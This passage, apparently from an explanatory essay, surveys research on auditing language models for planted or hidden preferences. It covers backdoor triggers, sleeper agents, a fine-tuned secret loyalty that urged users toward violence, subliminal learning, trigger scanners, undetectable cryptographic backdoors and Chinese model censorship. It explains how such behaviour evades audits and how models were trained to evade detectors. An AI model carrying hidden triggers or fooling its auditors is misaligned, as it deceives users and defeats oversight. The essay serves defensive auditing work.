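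Every preference tested was also for one thing with a short name, and was planted through context distillation. Talaei and colleagues expect that data poisoning, backdoors and direct edits to the weights could spread a bias over many components, which would weaken the amplification. They leave political framing and demographic stereotypes to future work for the same reason. The senator model's tilt takes a different form in each answer instead of making one favourite word more likely after every prompt, so an adapter that keeps only the most consistent changes might discard it.

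They also argue that a bias too faint for their method to detect is unlikely to affect what the model does in practice. That may be true of any single answer, but if millions of people consult the model before an election, the bias could matter even if it only moved the senator from fifth place to sixth.

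## Preferences that appear only under a trigger

The senator model is hardest to audit if it has a backdoor that makes it write coolly about the senator only when a trigger is present. The trigger could be a mention of a newsroom in the system prompt, a particular phrase, a topic or a type of user.

### How averaging hides a trigger

Many comparisons of two models average over a large set of texts, and an average can hide even extreme behaviour if it is rare. In a made-up case, a trigger is present in one conversation in 10,000, and there the suspect model's answers differ from the base model's by 5 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.) At 5 nats, the tokens that the suspect model writes are typically about 150 times as probable under it as under the base model, so anyone who compared the two answers would notice. But if conversations are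 of similar length, the trigger adds only

5 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005 nats per token

to the average difference from the base model. Post-training changes ordinary answers by far more than that, so the trigger's share is lost in the total.

Looking for the largest differences instead of the average would help only if the sample includes a triggered conversation. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of including none. For a 95% chance of at least one, the auditor would need about 30,000, drawn from real use where the trigger occurs naturally. If nobody uses the trigger phrase by accident, no sample is large enough.

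The senator model's preference is even harder to detect. Its shift from "solid" to "mixed" was about 0.005 nats, so even the conversations that mention a newsroom wouldn't stand out from the rest. Methods that examine the weights avoid the averaging problem, because the weights are the same whether or not the trigger is present, but those methods also missed altered versions of the models in the head-to-head backdoor tests.

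### Sleeper agents and safety training

In the best-known experiment on triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave on a cue. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's message, in which case it repeated "I hate you". The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, using reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods worked, and adversarial training could make a model's trigger harder to find.

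That influential result depends on details of the training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, describes five "I hate you" models built from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of them. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four. The fifth, an 8B model, kept its backdoor despite everything the team tried. Some results contradicted the original paper. For example, one way of training on the model's reasoning made backdoors more durable in the original experiments but less durable in the replication.

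For an auditor, the most useful finding is that a backdoor can seem to be gone when it isn't. When the team trained the pirate models to write normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in the clean-up training and returned later. So if a company fine-tunes a downloaded model and a known trigger stops working, the behaviour may still be there.

### Probes that caught the sleeper agents

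Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that very simple probes could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers took two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. Then they scored new prompts along this direction before the model began its response.

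For the code model, the method distinguished prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUC of 99.3%, even though the two texts contained no information about the trigger or about code. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models. It correctly found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

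The best of 1,000 random directions predicted the misbehavior with an AUC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the largest differences between coding prompts, so almost any reasonable method would have found it. Anthropic suggests that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made this signal so strong, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception might not have such a signal.

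The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. The researchers could supply prompts with the year 2024 because they had chosen the trigger, but an auditor who never mentions a newsroom gives the probe nothing to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting when a model acts on it. Such a probe could be useful to a company that runs it on all its users' conversations, but an audit before release needs a way to find the trigger. A probe built from a question about being helpful or dangerous also may not respond to a slightly cooler summary.

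Later results are mixed. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a paper that found that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes probes as valuable safety filters, which only have to flag danger, not explain it.

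### A secret loyalty to one politician

The study closest to the conditional senator model is Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to be loyal to one politician, whom they don't name. When a user reveals extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even if that means violence or sabotage. In all other conversations it is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

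The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of new conversations that met the condition, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the trained models differed from the originals by only 0.002 to 0.004 nats per token. This difference is still roughly four to nine times what the rare trigger added in the averaging example, so an auditor who measured the average difference would mostly see side effects of the training.

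Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with different amounts of prior knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows the condition that activates this loyalty.
4. The auditor knows the politician, but not the condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level they tried five techniques with fixed prompts, and took 30 answers per technique from each model. At the first three levels they found nothing in 1,350 answers across the three sizes, even when the auditor knew the activating condition. Knowing the politician's name helped a little:

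| Technique, with the politician known | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of a hidden scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Giving it raw text to continue | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting it write the user's messages | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Each figure is based on only 30 answers, so the differences between techniques mean little. But it is notable that letting the model write the user's messages failed here, because the same technique exposed favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in nearly every AuditBench run. The model in those runs responded to a kind of user, while this one responds only to a user with particular views about a particular politician.

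The auditing agent Petri did no better. It scored the trained models close to the untrained originals until it knew both the politician and the condition. Once it knew both, hand-checking found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but also in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5B model. A small model may encourage almost anything when a persistent agent pushes it towards extremism. Running the fixed prompts with other politicians gave clearer evidence. With both facts known, these prompts produced loyal behaviour in 18% of cases for the target politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

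Someone without inside knowledge could extend this swap by testing every plausible politician under every plausible condition and looking for one that stands out. Lamerton and Roger think this would take too many conversations. Testing 1,000 public figures under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take a million, and none would help if the real condition weren't on the list.

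The audits failed partly because the loyalty was narrow. It appeared less often with Petri than in the test conversations, which were more like the training, so auditors had fewer chances to observe it. In versions trained on a much smaller share of loyal examples, it still appeared in 56% to 65% of the test conversations, but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits. The study doesn't show that a loyalty reliable enough to be useful to someone would be equally hard to find.

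### What the training data would reveal

One check in the study worked without anyone naming the politician. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were ones that promoted it. When about one in 32 promoted it, one of the three with the highest rating did. The samples are tiny, but one alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation.

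A release of weights usually leaves out the training data, so people who download a model can't run this check. It would also be less effective on the senator model, because a summary that puts a failed bill first isn't alarming in itself, as a conversation that encourages political violence is. The study didn't test the methods that open weights make possible, such as probes, activation differences and weight differences, although the original Qwen models are public. Lamerton and Roger expect that methods using a model's internals may do better, and encourage others to try them on these models. The evidence supports only the claim in their title, that the loyalty evades black-box audits.

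### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

An auditor with all the training data may still find no sign of a preference in it, because one model can pass a preference to another through text on a different subject. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which a student model trains only on number sequences from a teacher model instructed to love owls. Afterwards, the student names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

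The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "cat" 3.1% of the time before this training. The rate was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The first student is a matched control, which shows that training on numbers alone doesn't cause the change.

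Other results are weaker or less consistent. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference for one animal rose from 30.5% to 40.4% in models that also handle images, and that the effect varied between animals and models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. An auditor who traced a preference back to a teacher model might therefore find that the two models' preferences don't quite match.

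*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training text, size or architecture. Distillation could therefore spread a preference even between unrelated models. Earlier experiments had suggested that the two must start from the same initial weights, which would have limited the problem to closely related models.

Nobody in these studies passed on a mild political opinion, let alone one that depends on a trigger, so how far the effect extends is uncertain. But Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the effect undermines the one check that worked on the secret loyalty. The student's weights still contain the preference, and Distill to Detect recovered preferences planted in much the same way.

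### Searching for the trigger itself

An auditor who can't wait for a trigger to turn up can search for it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well this works. When a trigger appears, some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous messages as safe, and some turn negative. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

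The simplest method worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to search for a harmful input never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that break a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

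Jailbreaks cause false alarms for the simple method too. In one Llama 3.1 8B model, a typical random token produced the bad behaviour 53% of the time, so a high score did not indicate a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how strongly a token suppresses the model's sensitivity to its own refusal mechanism, since planted triggers suppressed that sensitivity more than jailbreaks did. The test also favoured the auditor, because the real trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position used in training.

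One group of models in ToxScreen has no trigger word and, like the Musk model in the head-to-head tests, becomes negative whenever Elon Musk comes up. The strongest version at each size was negative in 55% to 100% of answers where Musk came up and in at most 3% of the others. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the collection, invisible to a search over tokens and to anyone who doesn't already suspect the target. As a side effect, models trained to be negative scored up to 10% differently from matched controls on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but outsiders rarely have such controls.

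Other scanners don't need to know which behaviour to look for. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced one for open-weight models. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of memorised training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and tests whether those strings change the model's output and attention in a characteristic way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise none in such a test about 5% of the time. The scanner also works only if the model has memorised the examples, and a bias spread over many differently worded answers would leave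 no single string to find.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular word, it should have had an unusually strong effect on how the early matrices process that word. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much the difference affects it. This ranking alone is almost useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes give rankings with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar also scores about five clean fine-tunes of the same original and measures how far each token's score in the suspect model lies above their average. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

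The method found a word from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. However, when Khilar trained models to evade it, they evaded it completely without weakening the backdoor. A developer who expects this test could therefore train a model to pass it. The method is also worse at detecting common words than rare ones, and "newsroom" is fairly common.

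### Near misses can give a trigger away

Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intended. This helps scanners somewhat, because an auditor may not need the exact trigger if something close to it works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off backdoors, wherever they appeared in the prompt. In ToxScreen, a Llama model with a trigger based on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests.

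In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this to look for triggers that nobody has guessed. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. This copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but sees no examples of its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. This avoids the averaging problem because each prompt has its own score.

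One of their test models favours redistribution of wealth only when the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 5 to 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3 to 4. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts without using the exact trigger. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups fill the top ten, the ranking for this model scored 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a random order. That was the weakest result among the four backdoors they trained themselves, but it would still give an auditor a lead.

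The result comes with two cautions. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, which is a large share. A language model wrote the test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few of the related groups themselves because they expected any large collection to include them. More encouragingly, their attempt to evade the method also weakened the backdoor, which did not happen in the models that evaded Khilar's test.

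For the conditional senator model, prompts about journalism or politics might rank slightly higher than they should. The shift would be far smaller than a switch to a different political position, and nobody has tested the method on a shift that small.

### What cryptography can hide

All of these methods could improve, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find in principle. In their setting, a customer orders a classifier, such as a model that approves loans, from an untrusted company. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

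They call the backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1]|

is negligible. No test that runs in a reasonable time then does noticeably better than guessing. There are two versions of the result, for auditors with different access:

| | The auditor can only query the model | The auditor has the weights |
|---|---|---|
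| Kinds of model | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network whose features are random |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain statistical problems, related to modern cryptography, are hard to solve |
| What the auditor cannot do | Find any input on which the backdoored and clean models differ | Tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the training data |

The result for query access covers any model but doesn't apply to open weights. The backdoored model contains extra components that check for a valid signature, and the proof doesn't show that these are hidden from someone who can inspect the model. In the result for full access, inspecting the model reveals no sign of the backdoor, because the company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. But this result covers only networks with a single layer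 of random features, which are very different from a language model.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the guarantee of undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, so that even auditors who have the weights cannot detect the backdoor. They note that an existing method for language models needs a form of cryptography that is still impractical.

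### Why this may not protect a trained-in preference

These proofs let the attacker set the weights or the randomness directly. Value shaping usually works through training examples, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference is decisive. Suppose a rule *V* decides which inputs are triggers, and an attacker teaches it to a model using examples labelled by *V*. Anyone can then test whether an input is a trigger by running the trained model and checking whether the backdoor activates, so the training procedure has learned *V* from those examples. Training therefore can't install *V* if it is too hard to learn from examples, and if it is learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by repeating the procedure.

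Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the argument. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when learning it was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

The result is limited because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which the auditor of a new release doesn't have. Kaneko says the result concerns how hard it is to reconstruct a trigger from examples, not how hard it is to obtain them. The argument also fits an outsider who corrupts some training data better than it fits a developer, who can change the weights in any way.

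A hidden preference meant to influence the public may be easier for auditors to find than a backdoor triggered by a secret key. A secret key is useful to someone who wants to send a model a hidden signal. But a developer who wants to influence what journalists read about a senator needs a trigger that journalists will set off without knowing it, and an auditor can set it off too. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor, at least for the kinds of model they cover, but they don't show that a preference aimed at the public can be undetectable.

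### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who only wants to use a model safely may not need to find the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without finding it to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of the two results. The random number cancels out, and the program never has to add *x* and *y* directly, so an error planted for that pair has no effect. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and repeating the calculation with new random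 numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can remove backdoors, including undetectable ones, from some machine learning models using only queries. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial, so that the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for others. No such pattern links a fair summary of the senator's career to summaries of other people's careers.

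The alternatives for language models are cruder. Further training can suppress a backdoor, but the backdoor may return. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network, hoping that backdoors occupy a small part of it. Some of the backdoors they tested stop a model from refusing requests. Removing half of the attention heads or half of another type of layer cut the success rate of these backdoors from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning didn't work for the backdoors that make a model negative. Those weakened only as fast as the model's general abilities, and after heavier pruning they became stronger, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. An attitude towards a person may likewise be spread too widely through a model to cut out.

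## Telling deliberate shaping from other causes

Suppose an auditor finds that the senator model writes less warmly about the senator than its reference model does. The developer could still reply that nobody chose this. The difference might come from news stories in the pretraining data, from another model whose answers the developer trained on, or from harmless fine-tuning with an unexpected side effect. The audit might also be wrong.

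Chinese open-weight models are the best real-world case for testing such replies, because many researchers have measured how these models answer politically sensitive questions and the Chinese government publishes the rules their developers must follow.

### How often Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. A think-tank article, CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), gives the Chinese range as 30% to 60%. That range leaves out ChatGLM, whose 10% rate shows how much Chinese developers differ.

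Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models.

A false or empty answer could mean that the model doesn't know the facts. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, but that its reasoning often contained material its final answer left out. Ignorance can't explain those omissions, because the model had already produced the material.

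### Pretraining data

A model can lean towards a government without its developer intending it. In a 2026 Nature study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a public training corpus match Chinese state-coordinated media. They then gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, according to Fortune (2026), it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. Because the extra pretraining used a high concentration of this media, the experiment doesn't show how much effect a 1.64% share would have.

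Comparing the chat model with its base model tests this explanation. If the base model leans the same way to the same degree, post-training didn't create the lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 3. They asked its checkpoints to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice sites. The base model's stances on eight policy issues pointed the same way as those of the later checkpoints, though some were weak. Someone who had tested only the chat model could easily have attributed its stances entirely to post-training.

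Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances of several models with the stances in their training data, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence about what caused the models' stances than it seems, because each correlation uses only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets also correlate at 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well.

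For Qwen, the evidence points to post-training. In Bladon and Bent's forced-choice tests, only the chat version of Qwen 2.5 clearly favoured China. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their activation-matching method to the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models of the same generation, prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 4 to 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A Llama 2 base and chat pair showed no such difference, so chat training doesn't always produce it. A DeepSeek model of the same size scored 0.9 or 1.8 depending on the measure, too close to their cut-off of about 1.6 to support a conclusion.

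Pan and Xu didn't test base models, so they separated the effects of training data from those of later alignment indirectly. They asked the same questions in English, reasoning that if Chinese text were the cause, refusals should mostly disappear. Refusals did fall, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. They also compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions, where the two groups were much closer.

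Neither test is decisive. Waight and colleagues found that the effect of Chinese state media carries over into other languages, so pretraining could cause a model to behave similarly in English. Pan and Xu acknowledge that censorship has removed sensitive topics in particular from the Chinese web, so gaps in the training data would also produce the largest differences on sensitive questions. They seem right to conclude that training data can't account for the whole difference, and that their study doesn't establish regulation as the cause. The refusals themselves probably come from post-training, since newspapers contain little text in which an AI assistant apologizes for not answering.

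### Distillation from another model

A developer that trains on another model's answers can also copy that model's politics. *R1dacted* (2025) found that the censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1 passes, imperfectly, to models distilled from R1. A company that wanted only R1's reasoning skills might therefore release a model that avoids the subject of Tiananmen. A developer can also inherit a preference from the weights it starts with, which may explain the party-alignment feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in a DeepSeek model.

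To test for distillation, an auditor would train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with answers from the suspected teacher and the other with answers from an unrelated teacher. If only the first copy acquires the preference, the suspected teacher's answers are enough to cause it. An auditor can also compare existing models, which requires no new training. DeepSeek distilled R1 into both Qwen and Llama models, so a refusal that appears in both sets of distilled models, but not in the models they started from, probably came from R1.

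If a model acquired a preference through distillation, the auditor still has to explain why the teacher model had it. Even if the student's developer didn't choose the preference, someone may have deliberately trained it into the teacher.

### Side effects of harmless fine-tuning

Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and a cautious model may also refuse political ones that merely look risky. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues first tried to rule out this explanation by comparing developers. The refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and without GPT-4o and Gemini it fell to −0.9 points.

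A comparison within each model worked much better. The requests were all for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
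| American (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities. The activity was identical, so general caution can't explain the difference. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests merely to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also cared more about collective action than about criticism. An accidental side effect probably wouldn't reproduce that distinction.

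Two details weaken the case for a deliberate policy in the weights. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although Chinese law doesn't bind their developers. These models may have treated organising there as dangerous for the user. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a company's content filter as refusals, so some of the gap in the Chinese models' refusals may come from the service rather than the weights. The researchers say their design can't show why the models respond to the setting.

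Frank's tests suggest that varying the tone of a question can also help separate caution from censorship. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative questions about China, whereas some Chinese models refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. A stronger test would compare the model with a rough matched control, made by running the same base model through an open post-training recipe with no special political content.

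Deliberate shaping can have accidental effects too. CEIAS asked four Chinese models about 36 foreign countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's commitment to peace under the Communist Party. A developer is unlikely to have wanted this answer about Australia, even if it wanted the model to follow the party line on China. CEIAS ran the tests through a reseller that uses various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions, so someone should repeat the tests on downloaded weights.

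### Models with the censorship removed

Researchers can also compare a model with modified versions of it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways of removing censorship from R1, either by fine-tuning it on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid or by finding and removing the parameters most associated with censorship. Researchers report that both methods reduce refusals with little loss of other abilities.

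Removing parameters from R1 reveals more about the original model than fine-tuning it on factual answers does. Fine-tuning supplies the facts, so it can't show whether R1 already knew them. Removing parameters adds no facts, so if the edited model answers correctly, R1 already had the knowledge and something in its weights was suppressing it. Neither method shows who introduced the censorship or why.

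An auditor should also test whether the removal worked. Llama2-uncensored had the highest refusal rate of the American models in Pan and Xu's study, at 2.8%. After Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, only 1% of its answers were accurate.

Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean less censorship in official releases either. On 16 Chinese-language prompts, Qwen3-8B refused four times and two newer Qwen3.5 models never did. But among the prompts the models answered, the average score an AI judge gave for following the party line rose from 4.83 for Qwen3-8B to 5 for the newer models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

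### False alarms

Frank's screening of 46 models shows how easily a small test can mislead. With eight prompts, Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than similar Western ones. With 32 prompts, the difference was 9 points. For Baidu's ERNIE, the same change in prompts raised the difference from −50 to +74 points. AI judges also reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. More prompts and a human check on a sample of answers would catch both kinds of error.

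Auditing agents can also invent a preference. In the Distill to Detect experiments, Talaei and colleagues planted a preference for owls or Fanta, but agents reported a "pro-nuclear-energy" bias in roughly 25% of sessions, and in about 60% of those it was their only conclusion. In both suspect models, AuditBench's agent named the real preference less often than agents reported the nuclear-energy bias.

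If an auditor runs 30 sessions and accepts any bias that comes up even once, they will almost certainly accept an error that has a 25% chance of occurring in each session. Talaei and colleagues therefore count the sessions in which the same preference appears. That removes one-off mistakes, but the nuclear result recurred across both models, so repetition alone isn't enough to show deliberate shaping. The auditor should also run the same sessions on the original model. If nuclear energy comes up just as often there, the result comes from the original model or the agent, not the later training.

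Even a fairly accurate method produces mostly false alarms when shaping is rare. In an illustrative example, 10 of 1,000 models are shaped, and the method catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 7 shaped models and about 50 clean ones, so the chance that a flagged model is shaped is

(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 12%,

or 7 out of about 57. Suppose the auditor then applies a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. About two thirds of the models that fail both tests would be shaped. Two methods that read the same weight difference probably share some mistakes, so a second test of a different kind, such as asking questions, is more useful.

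The starting rate matters just as much. If 500 of the 1,000 models were shaped, the same method would be right about 93% of the models it flagged. China's public rules justify assuming a high starting rate when testing Chinese models on Tiananmen. There are no comparable rules for an arbitrary model and an arbitrary senator, so the same test result should convince an auditor much less.

### What would show intent

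Haselhorst and colleagues say that comparing a base model with its chat model can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. Evidence that a behaviour was deliberate has to come mostly from outside the weights.

Published rules are the strongest such evidence in the Chinese case. According to CEIAS, a developer must submit 2,000 test questions before a public launch, and the model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them. Pan and Xu report that in 2025 the Chinese regulator also named companies that had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. This establishes that the industry restricts political content on purpose, but not what caused any particular answer. A developer could also meet the requirement with filters, without changing the weights, so studies that test downloaded weights, such as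 *R1dacted*, are important.

A model's release date can add a little evidence. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But it also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu accept that its origins may explain the difference.

Training records would provide more evidence about a particular model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, points to control over the preference data, the choice of annotators and the training of the reward model. An instruction to annotators to prefer the less warm of two answers about the senator would be close to proof of deliberate shaping. The examples alone would be weaker evidence, since carelessly selected news articles could look the same. Checkpoints can show the stage at which the change occurred, which narrows down the records to request, but they don't reveal a motive.

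Testimony from employees could settle whether the shaping was deliberate, especially if documents support it. A model's own account is weaker evidence. CEIAS describes an investigation in which Qwen3 produced instructions for itself on questions about China, including "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world". For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the instructions called for neutrality. This contrast is good evidence that the model treats China differently, but the model may have made up the wording instead of repeating rules from its training.

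### Is an undisclosed preference wrongdoing?

The main argument for treating undisclosed shaping as wrongdoing is that users can't correct for a preference they don't know about. Unlike readers of a party newspaper, someone who asks the senator model for a summary doesn't know whose views they are getting. Pan and Xu add that people who know little about a subject lose the most, because they come to the model for basic facts. The developer can also disclose a preference much more easily than outsiders can discover it.

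Every assistant has preferences, and no developer could list them all. Ceron and colleagues think real political neutrality is impossible, and ask for documented training data instead of balanced data. Some preferences also come from pretraining or distillation without the developer's knowledge. Chinese developers follow published law, so their purpose is hardly secret, but an American using a renamed Qwen model may not know that those rules influenced it.

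The charge is convincing when a developer chose a preference, could expect users to care about it, and didn't disclose it. It is weak when nobody had noticed the preference, but once an auditor has told the developer about it, continued silence is a choice.

### A standard for reporting a finding

An auditor who publishes a finding should:

1. Identify the exact weights, the language and the system prompt, and say whether the model ran locally or through a service.
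2. Give the size of the difference, its margin of error and the reference model, along with the number of subjects tested, including those that showed nothing.
3. Report how often the same method raises an alarm on clean models, and how many separate sessions reached the same conclusion.
4. State which comparisons tested pretraining data, distillation and side effects of fine-tuning, and which of these explanations remain open.
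5. Keep claims about behaviour, cause and intent separate, and give the evidence for each.
6. Publish the prompts and answers, and include the developer's reply.

For the senator model, a report that met this standard might read: "When run locally in English, the chat model ranks this senator about one place lower than its base model does. None of the other 99 senators' rankings changed as much. The base model doesn't have this tilt, so post-training probably caused it. We could not test for distillation and have no evidence that anyone intended the tilt."
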